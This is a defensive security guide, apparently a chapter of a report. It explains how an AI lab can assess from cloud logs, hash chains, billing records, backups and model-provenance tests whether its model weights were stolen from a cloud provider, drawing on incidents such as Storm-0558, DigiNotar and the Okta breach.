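The best such event for a lab is often the creation of the weights. If the lab finished training a model in March, nobody could have stolen the finished model in January, although they could have taken a checkpoint. The lab could also use the day it first placed the weights with the provider, or the day a weakness the intruder needed first appeared, such as Microsoft's 2022 change that let a consumer key open enterprise mail. This last limit fails if the intruder had another way in.

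Without a firm limit of this kind, the table should start on the day the weights first arrived at the provider. This usually makes the coverage look worse. A lab that starts its table at the first known malware is assuming there was no earlier malware, and should state that assumption next to the result.

### A coverage table for a lab

In this example, a lab places model M with a provider on 1 January and the provider reports an intrusion on 30 June, so the table covers 181 days. An attacker who had taken over part of the provider's systems, or one of the lab's accounts, could reach the weights in several ways.

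An attacker could read the stored files through the normal storage service, or take a backup or a snapshot, which is a copy of an entire disk at one moment. If the files or copies were encrypted, the attacker would also need the key service. Someone who controlled the layer beneath a rented machine might instead read the decrypted weights from its memory.

Intruders can use the other routes through staff accounts. An intruder who logs in as an engineer can do whatever that engineer can, and the log will contain the engineer's name. The lab and the provider each keep the records for their own staff accounts.

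The model's outputs are a less direct route. Someone can train another model on its answers to a great many questions, which produces an imitation. The claim above covers only copying the weights, and the lab should say so if readers might assume it also covers imitation. Outputs still belong in the table because someone who controls the software that runs the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies.

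The dates in this table are invented, but the lab could fill in the same columns for a real incident:

| Route | Record a theft should leave | Who holds it | Dates that survive | Share of 181 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage reads | Each read of a weight file, with account and time | Lab | 1 March to 30 June | 67% |
| Disk snapshots and backups | Creation, copying or sharing of a snapshot or backup | Lab | 2 April to 30 June | 50% |
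| Key service | Each request to decrypt | Lab | 1 January to 30 June | 100% |
| Host machine's memory | Actions in the layer beneath the rented machine | Provider | 1 to 30 June | 17% |
| Lab staff accounts | Logins and commands | Lab | 1 January to 30 June | 100% |
| Provider staff accounts | Logins and administrative actions | Provider | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Model outputs | Questions and replies | Lab | 1 to 30 June | 17% |

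The records can support the claim only for days when every route has a record, because a thief needs just one unrecorded route. There are at most 30 such days, all in June, and none if the provider turns out to have no records of its own staff's actions. Averaging the six known figures in the last column gives about 58%, which is misleading because it doesn't measure how many days have every route covered. The lab could not support its claim for the whole period from these records alone, however carefully it searched them.

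The provider's row should stay in the table, marked "not yet known". Leaving it out, or counting it as covered because the provider has reported no problem, would hide the most important gap. The lab needs the provider to state which records it keeps of this route, the first and last dates the surviving records cover, and whether it has searched them. A reply that the provider "found no unauthorised access" does not give the lab any of this information.

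A complete record in one row can sometimes make up for gaps in another. In the example, the log of storage reads is missing for January and February. A thief who copied encrypted weight files in January would also have needed the key, and the key service recorded every request for the full 181 days. That record can cover the storage and snapshot routes too, provided that every stored copy was encrypted throughout and the thief had no other way to get the key. It is little help with the memory route, because a thief who reads memory takes the weights after the machine has decrypted them.

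The lab could also narrow its claim to fit the table. It might say that it had searched a complete record of decryption requests since 1 January and accounted for every one. This claim is weaker than "nobody copied the weights", but the records can support it, and readers can see which routes it leaves open.

These dates show only that a record exists. The lab has to test separately whether a theft would have been visible in it and whether the intruder could have deleted or altered it.

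### Which cloud logs are off by default

Gaps like the one in January and February usually have an ordinary cause, which is that nobody had turned the logging on. Cloud companies tend to record administrative changes automatically, because there are relatively few of them. They leave it to the customer to record reads of data, which can run to millions a day and which the customer must pay to store. The published defaults of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in 2025 followed this pattern:

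| Activity | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads of stored files | Off until the customer enables it | Off until the customer enables it | Off until the customer enables it |
| Decryption requests to the key service | On, 90 days | Off until the customer enables it | Off until the customer enables it |
| Administrative changes, such as making a disk snapshot | On, 90 days | On, 90 days | On, 400 days |

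A lab that had never changed these settings would have no read logs for its weight files at any of the three providers. At Azure and Google Cloud, it would also have no log of decryption requests, so it could not use the key service's logs to fill the gap.

Even with logging turned on, how long the records last depends on the provider and the customer's choices. Google Cloud kept these optional logs for 30 days by default. AWS delivered them to storage that the customer controls, where they stay until the customer deletes them. At Azure, the period depended on where the customer chose to send them. Two labs that both "enabled logging" at the same provider can therefore have quite different tables.

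The table needs to show the settings that applied on each date of the intrusion, because providers change their defaults and a lab's own administrators may have changed its settings. Evidence of those settings can also expire. Turning a log on or off is an administrative change, and AWS and Azure keep their standard record of such changes for only 90 days, so the evidence would then be gone unless the lab had exported it.

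Cost is a weaker excuse for not logging reads of model weights than of most other data. If a lab's machines read weight files a million times a day and each log entry takes up a kilobyte, a year of entries would come to 365 gigabytes, about a third of the size of one copy of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. A lab may not be able to afford to log every read of every file, but it can log reads of its weight files and keep the entries for as long as the model matters.

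### Dwell time against retention

Whether 30 or 90 days of logs is enough depends on how long the intruder stayed hidden. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, reported a global median dwell time of 11 days for 2024, but that figure includes criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. Spies are more likely to steal model weights, and they have more reason to stay hidden. In 2025, Mandiant reported an average dwell time of 393 days for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used for espionage against targets including technology companies and law firms.

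A 90-day log would cover the last 23% of a 393-day stay. Google Cloud's 400-day log of administrative changes would barely cover the whole stay, but 393 days is an average, so some of the intruders had stayed longer.

KT, another South Korean carrier, had this problem in both of its recent breaches. In one, intruders connected to KT's network from October 2024 to September 2025 using credentials from lost KT equipment. KT kept its system logs for only one to two months, so investigators could not confirm whether more data had leaked outside that period, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*.

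The other breach involved malware on KT's servers. South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), found that KT had known of the infections since March 2024 but dealt with them without analysing whether any data had leaked. The regulator widened its investigation to these servers in November 2025, 20 months later. By then the relevant network logs were unavailable, and the regulator could not determine what had happened on 38 infected servers. KT had also deleted logs from ten servers, but with retention this short, a delay of a few months could have had the same result even if KT had acted in good faith.

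Missing logs also hinder police investigations. Japan's National Police Agency (2025) surveyed 635 unsolved cases from 2024 in which suspects had used the internet and counted 687 obstacles to tracing the suspects. Missing logs and similar records accounted for 153 of these obstacles (22%), second only to complications abroad.

The US government requires its own agencies to keep logs for much longer. In August 2021, the Office of Management and Budget told them to keep most of the logs listed in its memorandum M-21-31 for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search them quickly, and then for another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. The memorandum was not written for private companies, but a lab can use the total of 30 months as a benchmark.

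If SK Telecom had kept its firewall logs for 30 months, the logs available on 24 April 2025 would have gone back to late October 2022. Even this standard would have left the team without firewall logs for the first months of the intrusion, covering about 87% of the 1,045 days since the earliest malware known as of May and 67% of the 1,358 days since the first intrusion in the final report. M-21-31 required agencies to keep full recordings of network traffic for only 72 hours because they take up so much space.

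Before starting the five steps, a lab that learns of an intrusion should export every log that might fill a row and ask the provider in writing to suspend deletion of its own logs. Most of these logs lose their oldest day each time a new one is added. In the lab example, the record of disk snapshots went back to 2 April when the provider reported the intrusion. If the lab had spent two weeks agreeing on the scope of its investigation before exporting that log, it would have permanently lost the entries for 2 to 15 April.

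## Testing whether the records would have shown a theft

A log can cover every day of an intrusion and still contain no trace of a theft that happened. The absence of a trace counts as evidence against theft only if the system would have written an entry when the thief copied the data, the entry would have survived until investigators looked, and their search would have found it.

### Would the system have written an entry?

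CISA tried to repeat the Storm-0558 intrusion to test whether MailItemsAccessed, the log behind the State Department's alerts, would show the theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that CISA could not forge a login token without the stolen key, so it used tokens similar to the intruder's that it had generated through Microsoft's web mail. It then extracted mail through the same API the intruder had used (a channel through which one program requests data from another). CISA worked out what to imitate from the State Department's logs and its own knowledge of Exchange Online.

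CISA's version skipped the first step of the real intrusion, forging a token. This probably matters little, because the log records access to mail, which happens after the server has accepted a token. Later forensic work on the intruder's tools confirmed that CISA had reproduced everything else accurately. This supports CISA's conclusion that the intruder had to leave entries in the log.

A customer that had this log for the whole period and could explain every entry therefore had good evidence that Storm-0558 had not read its mail. CISA tested only the method this group used, so its result does not establish whether the log would reveal an intruder who read mail in some other way.

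Two years later, a researcher found a way into Microsoft's cloud that would have left customers with much less to search. The flaw was in Entra ID, which manages logins and accounts for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, explains that it let him act as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in any organisation's tenant, except possibly those in Microsoft's separate national clouds. He tried the individual steps only in his own tenants and reported the flaw, now numbered CVE-2025-55241, on 14 July 2025.

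The evidence in a victim's logs depended on what the attacker did. Obtaining the actor token the attack required created no log anywhere. The attacker could then have read the victim's directory through an older Microsoft API that did not log requests, exposing users' personal details, security policies and keys that unlock encrypted laptops. Changing something in the directory usually created an audit entry, which identified a real administrator and would have looked legitimate to most readers. However, the entry showed the name of a Microsoft service where the administrator's name should have been, and Mollema published a search for that mismatch.

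Someone who wanted mail or files, rather than the directory, would have had to change something first, for example by creating a new account. A tenant with complete audit logs could therefore provide some evidence that nobody had used the flaw to reach its mail, but it could not show from its own logs that nobody had read its directory.

Microsoft fixed the flaw within three days of the report. In a public notice on 4 September, quoted by SecurityWeek, it said the vulnerability "requires no customer action to resolve". That was true of the repair, but customers who wanted to know whether anyone had used the flaw still had to search for signs of it, and they had little time. Mollema published his search on 17 September, two months after the fix. By then, a tenant that kept its audit logs for 30 days had lost every entry from before the fix.

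Mollema also reports that Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal telemetry, but he does not say what that telemetry recorded or how far back it went. Microsoft could have tested it by looking for Mollema's own use of the flaw, since he could have told them when he used it. If the telemetry recorded his test reads, Microsoft's failure to find anyone else's is fairly strong evidence that there were none in the period covered. If it did not, that failure is almost no evidence about whether other people had read directories. The published accounts do not establish whether the telemetry recorded his reads.

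Microsoft has since reduced its use of actor tokens, and according to slides from a later talk by Mollema, Exchange Online and SharePoint Online no longer accept them. As with the default settings for cloud storage, the missing log entries were mainly for reads rather than changes. A lab therefore needs to know whether its storage log records reads by the provider's internal services as well as by ordinary accounts.

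### Would the entry have survived?

In the KT malware case, the relevant network logs were unavailable, so PIPC could not establish what had happened on 38 infected servers. It had reason to suspect data theft, because the same intruders had stolen personal information about some KT employees and partner companies through a flaw in one of KT's websites. A government investigation team had counted 41 infected servers, but PIPC excluded three on a different network that did not process personal data.

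KT deleted its logs from ten servers in April 2025, during a review of its servers for malware. It later told PIPC that it had no data about infected servers. After forensic examiners discovered the deletions, KT changed its account and submitted, past the deadline, logs it had kept separately. An investigator who accepted KT's first answer would have missed both the deletions and the surviving logs.

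At LG U+, another South Korean carrier, the servers themselves disappeared. On 18 July 2025 the Korea Internet & Security Agency received an anonymous tip that someone had leaked server information and data on about 40,000 accounts from the company's system for managing account privileges. It told LG U+ the next day. According to The Asia Business Daily, events then ran as follows:

- On 31 July LG U+ physically disposed of a management server.
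- On 12 August it upgraded the operating system of the server that the intruder was suspected of hacking.
- On 13 August it notified the agency that it had found "no traces of a security breach".
- On 24 October a joint public-private team began its investigation.

The team said it could not investigate traces of the breach because of the reinstallation and disposal. MLex's *South Korea faults KT in femtocell breach probe* (2025) adds that the science ministry also blamed false submissions. PIPC found that the leaked data had been held in the privilege-management system, so the system did lose data, but nobody could establish whether the intruder had taken more. The government asked the police to determine whether LG U+ acted deliberately. Whether or not it did, a search of that server after 12 August for traces of the intruder could provide almost no support for a negative finding.

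South Korean law lets PIPC seek punishment for evidence tampering that happens during an investigation, but not for tampering before it begins. PIPC wants to close this gap and to gain the power to order companies to preserve evidence when an incident happens. A lab investigating its provider has no such power, but it can use the contract to require the provider to preserve disks and logs.

Logs can also disappear without anyone deleting them. In September 2024, a fix to Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in its monitoring agents, the programs that send logs from individual machines to a central platform. Some agents began to fail at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Microsoft's review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, over more than two weeks, customers lost some of the data from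 products including Entra and Sentinel, a service that many companies use to search for intruders. The problem ended on 19 September according to the notice to customers, quoted by Business Insider, but *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security*, by the security company Mitiga, reports that it lasted until 3 October for some services.

A partial loss like this is easy to miss because the log still has entries for every day. A coverage table built from its first and last dates would mark all of September as covered. Microsoft said that it had told all affected customers and that the fault was not related to any security compromise. Even so, a customer whose intruder was active that month could not know what the missing entries would have shown.

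A lab can detect such faults by having every machine send a short message to the log at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. If the messages from one machine stop for an hour, the lab knows it cannot rely on that machine's log for that hour. The lab can also have each machine number its entries before sending them, so that a jump from entry 5,012 to 5,020 shows that seven are missing.

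### Logs that the intruder controlled

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and issued false certificates in July. DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and at the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August someone publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran.

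The security company Fox-IT then investigated. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) report that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates and had full administrative rights on them. The servers generally stored their own logs, and the team found signs of tampering. It identified 531 false certificates but warned that the list was incomplete. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records, which suggested that there were more certificates nobody had seen.

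The team could treat a suspicious entry in these logs as a lead, though an inconclusive one. It could not conclude from a lack of suspicious entries that nothing had happened, because the intruder had been able to delete them. Any company in this position should apply the same rule. If an intruder had administrator rights on the machine that stores a log, a clean result from that log is almost no evidence that nothing happened after the intruder gained those rights. It is also little evidence about earlier dates if the intruder could delete old entries.

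*Black Tulip* also considers a barrier that did not depend on these logs. To issue a certificate, the intruder needed a private key that was active in a separate, hardened device, and staff activated the keys with smartcards. For one certificate authority, the smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, and if nobody had left the key active beforehand, the intruder could not have used that key. DigiNotar could not provide records of when staff had used the other smartcards. Some servers had also been signing lists automatically, which showed that their keys were active. Since nobody could identify every false certificate, the rules of the certificate system required all certificates from the affected authorities to be revoked.

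A copy of the logs on a machine that the intruder did not control would have helped the DigiNotar investigators a great deal. The South Korean government similarly told KT to set up central log management and keep system logs for at least a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Femtocell Hacking*. The log copy should be in append-only storage, where new entries can be added but old ones cannot be changed or deleted until a set date. The storage also needs separate administrators and passwords. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the lab's main administrator account may be able to take over the log store too.

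### How a hash chain reveals a missing entry

Even a separate store has administrators, and an outsider may not want to take their word that the log is complete. A hash chain lets the outsider check. It gives each entry a hash, which is a checksum computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry alters all the later hashes.

In a toy version that readers can check by hand, each log entry gives the number of files that an account read. The entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of the result when the previous fingerprint is multiplied by 3 and the number of files is added. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

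| Entry | Files read | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 × 12 + 40 = 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 × 76 + 5 = 233 | 33 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 × 33 + 12 = 111 | 11 |

After entry 4, the lab sends the fingerprint 11 to an outside auditor. An intruder later deletes entry 2, in which an account read 40 files, and recalculates the later fingerprints. Entry 3 now gives 3 × 12 + 5 = 41, and the last entry gives 3 × 41 + 12 = 135, so the chain ends in 35. This doesn't match the auditor's 11, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log.

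The auditor's copy is essential because the intruder's shortened chain is consistent with itself, and someone who had only the altered log would find nothing wrong with it. Real systems use much stronger hashes, usually 256 bits, because under the toy rule anyone could find different entries that end in 11.

A matching fingerprint proves that the entries up to that point are the same, and in the same order, as when the lab sent it. This would have been valuable at DigiNotar. But there are several things it cannot prove:

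- It cannot show that the system wrote an entry for every event. A perfect chain of Entra ID audit entries would still have had nothing about directory reads.
- It cannot show that an entry was true when it entered the chain. If an intruder uses an engineer's account, the chain faithfully preserves the engineer's name.
- It does not protect entries written after the last fingerprint left the building. If the lab sends one every hour, up to an hour of entries could change without the auditor noticing.
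- It cannot restore anything. The auditor in the example learns that the log has changed but not that the missing entry recorded 40 files.

The last problem is the reason to keep a full copy of the log elsewhere as well as its fingerprints. The hourly gap is easier to deal with, because a fingerprint is only 32 bytes and the lab could send one every minute.

### Would the search have found it?

In autumn 2023, an intruder got into the customer support system at Okta, which sells login services to other companies. Okta had logs of what the intruder downloaded, but its investigators looked through them for two weeks without finding the downloads.

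Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, explains why Okta's log search missed the intruder's access to files that customers had attached to support cases. The system logs a different type of event, with a different record number, depending on whether someone opens a file from within a case or from a general list of files. Okta's investigators searched the logs linked to support cases, but the intruder had opened the files from the general list.

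Customers had reported suspicious activity on 29 September and 2 October. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing on the customer's side. On 13 October, one customer, the security company BeyondTrust, supplied an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta searched for the address across all event types and on 16 October found previously unseen activity linked to an account. It disabled the account the next day.

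On 18 October, Okta noticed that its logs lacked the intruder's final hours of access because the support system delivered logs with a delay. When it repeated the search, it found more stolen files and one more target, the internet company Cloudflare. On 19 October, it alerted all customers with a registered security contact and told each one whether it had been affected. On 3 November, Bradbury wrote that Okta had finished its investigation and that 134 customers, less than 1%, had been affected. Nearly all the others had therefore been told that they were not affected.

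On 29 November Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of its support system. Krebs on Security (2023) notes that the company had more than 18,000 customers. The theft affected all customers of Okta's two main products except those in two US government environments that used a separate support system. For 99.6% of the users, the stolen report contained no contact details other than a name and an email address, which is much less serious than the theft of login tokens from some of the 134 customers. But customers who had relied on the October alert had wrongly believed for six weeks that the intruder had taken nothing relating to them.

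The intruder ran the report on 28 September, the first day of the intrusion, and Okta had a record of it. According to Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023), Okta generated the same report in its first investigation to see what it contained, but used filters that made it shorter. In November, staff recreated the intruder's reports by hand and noticed that the file in the download log was larger than theirs. When they removed the filters, their file was much closer in size to the logged one. An outside forensics firm, Stroz Friedberg, later confirmed that there was no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had by then reported.

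Okta's search improved when it started with the intruder's address instead of a type of event. A lab should likewise collect all activity by a suspect account or address, then explain every kind of event in the result. It should repeat each search after the slowest log has had time to arrive. It should also compare the volume of data in different records, since a difference in file size exposed Okta's largest omission.

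An intruder's entries are harder to find when the activity resembles normal work. Ordinary mail programs generate many MailItemsAccessed entries, so an intruder who must leave an entry may still go unnoticed. CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) attributes the State Department's success partly to a baseline of normal activity, such as which applications usually opened mailboxes. For model weights, a baseline might list which machines load each file and how often. A lab with ten such machines can account for every read much more easily than one with ten thousand.

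### Staging a harmless copy

The most direct way to find out whether records would show a theft is to simulate one and check them. In 2023, CISA ran a simulated attack called SILENTSHIELD against a US federal agency. According to Nadeau (2024), the agency failed to respond effectively and lacked sufficient controls to log the attack. An exercise like this can reveal gaps in logging before an investigation depends on the missing records.

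A lab can run a narrower exercise for each row of its coverage table:

1. Make a decoy with the same size and file format as the weights, but fill it with random numbers. Store it with the same encryption, permissions and logging as the real files.
2. Get the provider's written permission. Tell the few people who need to know, but not the analysts who will search the logs.
3. Copy the decoy by each route, starting from the kind of access that the intruder had. Write down the time, the account and the amount of data.
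4. Wait until the slowest log should have arrived. Check which sources recorded the copy and whether the entry reached the separate log store.
5. Ask the analysts to search the period in the same way as they searched the real intrusion, and compare their findings with the list.

Using a decoy means nobody needs to expose the real weights. The decoy should be full-sized in at least some of the tests, since a small file would show little about whether traffic counts and volume alerts can detect the removal of a terabyte.

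For the lab in the earlier example, which had placed model M with a provider, part of the result might look like this:

| Route | Did the system write an entry? | Did it reach the separate store? | Did the analysts find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage reads | Yes | Yes, after five minutes | Yes |
| Disk snapshots | Yes | Yes | No, they had searched only for file reads |
| Lab staff accounts | Yes | No, it stayed on the engineer's machine | Yes |
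| Host machine's memory | Not in any log the lab holds | Not applicable | No |
| Provider staff accounts | Not tested, because the provider refused | Not tested | Not tested |

The storage log passed the test, so the lab can use its clean result for the dates it covers. The analysts failed to find the snapshot, but they can easily correct this by searching the old logs again for snapshot events. The staff log is usable only if the intruder never had administrator rights on the engineers' machines. The lab has no tested evidence of its own about the host machine's memory or the provider's staff, so it must rely on the provider for both.

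A provider can take part without giving the lab access to its internal logs. The lab could stage a copy without telling the provider when, then ask it to report what it saw. Something like this happened by accident during CISA's re-enactment in a test tenant in Microsoft's cloud. When CISA contacted Microsoft about its work, Microsoft confirmed that it had observed the test. Microsoft was probably looking for exactly that activity by then, so its success is weaker evidence of what it would have noticed in May, before anyone knew of the intrusion.

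A few successful tests do not show that a record is complete. A log that misses a quarter of all copies would record ten test copies in a row about 6% of the time. Ten tests spread over different regions, machines and times of day also reveal more than ten through the same account on the same machine, because an overlooked setting may affect logging under only some of those conditions.

The main weakness of testing after a breach is that the lab tests the systems as they are now. If an administrator switched on read logging in March, a successful test in July does not show that the logs would have recorded a theft in January. The lab can try to rebuild the old configuration on a test system, or compare the entries from the test with those that legitimate copies left at the time. The evidence is much stronger if the lab ran the same tests before the intrusion and kept the results.

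It also needs to repeat the tests, because logging can stop working after a software change. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative event that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents failed to log in August and September 2025. Microsoft repaired the logging by 5 October, but two of the four later stopped appearing reliably, and the problem remained when Datadog published its findings in March 2026. A customer who tested the repair only once, in early October, could have kept trusting those logs for five months.

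## Other traces when logs are missing

When a log has expired or fails a test of this kind, investigators can turn to records that someone kept for another reason, or to traces that the intruder left elsewhere. Each source covers different dates and is in different hands:

| Trace | What it can show | How long it usually lasts | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder's own servers and tools | Stolen files, targets and methods | Until the intruder wipes the server or stops renting it | The hosting company, or police with a court order |
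| Stored traffic recordings | Who exchanged what with whom, though encryption hides most content | Hours or days, rarely months | Whoever made the recording |
| Bills and storage counters | Totals of reads, decryption requests and data sent | Years for invoices, less for hourly detail | The lab for its own account, the provider for the rest |
| Backups and disk images | Files and logs as they were on one day | As long as the backup schedule allows | The lab or the provider |
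| Flow records | Which addresses exchanged data, when and how much | Weeks or months | The provider and other network operators |
| Later use or sale | That someone has a copy | No limit, but it may never happen | Whoever runs or sells the model |

Any of these can reveal a theft. Recordings, bills, backups and flow records can also support a negative finding, because an investigator can work out which systems and dates they cover.

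### The server that Storm-0558 rented

Storm-0558 read its victims' mail from virtual private servers rented from hosting companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the US government served legal process on one such company, based in the United States, and on 21 June 2023 obtained an image (a complete copy) of a server's disk. This was five days before Microsoft discovered that the group was forging tokens. The FBI and CISA analysed the image separately and learned details of the group's intrusion attempts and what it did afterwards.

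This was presumably the seized server that revealed the State Department's thirteenth compromised mailbox, which the department had not found from its premium mailbox log. CISA and the FBI wrote in July 2023 that they knew of no other audit log that would have detected the activity. The department had the best log available but still needed evidence from the intruder's side to complete its list of compromised mailboxes.

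Investigators can also use a seized server to test their log search. Suppose the server lists ten compromised mailboxes and the search had already found nine. If the listed mailboxes were no easier to find than others, the search finds about 90% of compromised mailboxes, and it has probably missed some that the server does not list. A lab could make the same comparison with any of its files found on an intruder's server.

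The investigators were fortunate to get this image. Microsoft told the Board that the group had used more sophisticated covert networks before. Microsoft believed that an earlier disruption had forced the group onto simpler servers that were easier to identify. The hosting company was also within reach of US law. If the group had worked through hacked home routers or rented servers in an uncooperative country, the investigators might have had no disk to copy.

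A disk image covers one server at one moment. The group could have moved files elsewhere or wiped them before 21 June, and it had used eight other addresses earlier in the campaign. Finding none of a lab's weights on an intruder's server is therefore weak evidence that the intruder took none.

### Searching old traffic for Heartbleed attacks

Few organisations keep full recordings of network traffic for long. Where recordings survive, investigators can search them for a method of attack that nobody knew about at the time. Researchers did this in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt connections.

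An attacker exploited Heartbleed by sending a server a short message labelled as much longer. The server replied with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, which might contain passwords or private keys. OpenSSL released the faulty version on 14 March 2012 and disclosed the bug on 7 April 2014, so anyone who found it early could have used it for two years. Dark Reading's *Debugging The Myths Of Heartbleed* explains that an attacked server was unlikely to contain evidence of the attack, but stored network traffic would.

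Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, searched recordings from four networks. The type and length of each message travel unencrypted even in a protected connection, so their detector could recognise an attack without decrypting anything. They had these recordings from before the disclosure:

| Network | Dates searched |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | February–March 2012, February–March 2013, and from 23 January 2014 |
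| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center | From February 2014 |
| International Computer Science Institute | April 2014 |
| A decoy server in Amazon's cloud | From November 2013 |

They found no attempt to exploit the bug on any of these networks up to 7 April. The detector recorded its first attack 21 hours and 29 minutes after the disclosure, and then 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, though many came from services that checked websites for the bug. These later detections make the earlier result much stronger because they show that the detector worked.

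Durumeric and colleagues concluded that nobody had scanned widely for vulnerable servers during the recorded periods, but that someone could have at other times. The Berkeley recordings go back furthest but cover only 152 of the 755 days (20%) from the faulty release to the disclosure. The three research networks together had about 203,000 addresses, or 0.005% of all IPv4 addresses. A scan of the whole internet would have reached these networks, unlike an attack on a single bank.

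According to LinuxSecurity's *Heartbleed Exploitation*, Ars Technica described two logs that may show attacks from months before the disclosure, though one may have been a false alarm. Finding no attacks in recordings from four networks does not refute reports from other networks.

A lab that finds an old recording should test its detector on a known transfer of weight files and limit its conclusion to the network and dates that the recording covers.

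### Bills, backups and flow records

Cloud companies charge for many of the events they can log, including file reads, decryption requests and data sent to the internet. They meter these events even if the customer never turned on logging, and businesses usually keep invoices for years for tax reasons.

In the earlier example, the lab had no log of storage reads for January and February. Suppose a machine reads 200 files each time it loads model M, and the lab's deployment records show 400 loads in January. The storage bill for January should show 80,000 reads. If it shows 80,200, the extra 200 reads are exactly enough to copy the whole model once more, and the lab needs to explain them.

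Real counts are less exact, because software retries failed reads and may split a large file into many requests. The lab should first use months with complete logs to measure how many reads a load normally takes and how much this varies. If the monthly total varies by 1%, or 800 reads, up to four extra copies could go unnoticed. Decryption requests may be easier to reconcile, since there are usually fewer of them.

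A bill also gives only totals, not which account made each read. Providers often don't charge for moving data within a region, so a thief could copy the weights to another tenant's storage in the same region without increasing the outbound data charge. Reads made beneath the storage service may not appear on the lab's bill, so the lab would have to ask the provider for its internal counters.

Backups can restore logs that the original system has deleted. If a server keeps its logs for 30 days and the lab backs up the whole server on the first of every month, each backup contains the previous 30 days of logs. A year of these backups would miss only seven days, one in each 31-day month. Some backup plans leave out log folders to save space, so the lab needs to check whether its backups include them. If two backups cover some of the same dates, they can also expose tampering when an entry from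 those dates appears in the first but not the second.

A disk image can reveal more than an ordinary backup, because it may include remnants of deleted files. If a thief made a compressed copy of the weights on one of the lab's machines and later deleted it, its name and size might remain in the file system's records. Normal use gradually overwrites these remnants, so the lab should image suspect machines before rebuilding them.

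Flow records are summaries that network operators keep to manage capacity and trace faults. They list the two addresses in a connection, the time and the amount of data, but not its content. Many operators save space by sampling, for example by recording one packet in every 1,000. At that rate, they would probably miss a stolen password file that fits into five packets, but they would record about 700,000 of the roughly 700 million packets in a terabyte. A thief can still spread the transfer over many addresses or disguise it as normal traffic. Live measurement at the lab's own boundary is better evidence than sampled records. A lab usually can't demand flow records from an outside operator and may need the police to request them before they expire.

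### Testing whether a model descends from stolen weights

Sometimes the stolen data itself turns up. If a stranger offers a lab's weights for sale, the lab can ask for a few thousand consecutive weights from a layer it picks at random. A seller who can supply the correct values has at least part of the model, because nobody could guess them. Theft is harder to establish when another company releases a new model that seems suspiciously like the lab's own.

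A checksum identifies only exact copies of a model file, and a thief can easily alter the file. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists several ways to do so: fine-tuning (a short period of further training), pruning (removing some of the weights), storing each weight in fewer bits, and reordering the weights. All of these can hide the model's origin while preserving most of its abilities.

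Tests of whether one model descends from another rely on the random numbers that training starts from. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they are trained on the same data, while fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this to calculate the chance that two independently trained models would be as similar as the pair in question. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines several measures, including how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer.

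If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the lab has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) sends two models the same short random prompts and counts how often their next word or word fragment matches. It then checks whether the two agree more often than the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated models.

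*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the original model's training data to detect copies. Models memorize later examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern. The lab measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of many training examples and checks whether it rises with the example's position in the training order. If the lab shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance.

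| Test | What the lab needs from the suspect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights | Identified every related pair among 210 pairs of 21 models |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | Matched 13 of 13 derived models to the right parent, with no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probabilities for given texts | For all but six of more than 40 derived models, odds of about 1 in 100 million or less that chance would produce the pattern |
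| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | 90–95% of the matches it reported were right, and it found 80–90% of the derived models |

The perfect scores come from small samples. With no false matches in 107 pairs, the true false-match rate could still be almost 3%, and with 13 hits out of 13, the test could still miss about 20% of derived models. These 95% limits treat the pairs as independent, but many pairs share a model, so the real uncertainty is larger. Bin Adil and Aamir also deliberately left two difficult models out of the score. One had grown from 32 layers to 48, and the tool reported no match with its parent.

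The results for online services also need care, because the share of correct matches depends on how many of the tested models really are derived. If a lab screened a thousand unrelated services for one stolen model, a much larger share of its matches would be false. Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion weights, and mainly considered people who were not trying to evade the test.

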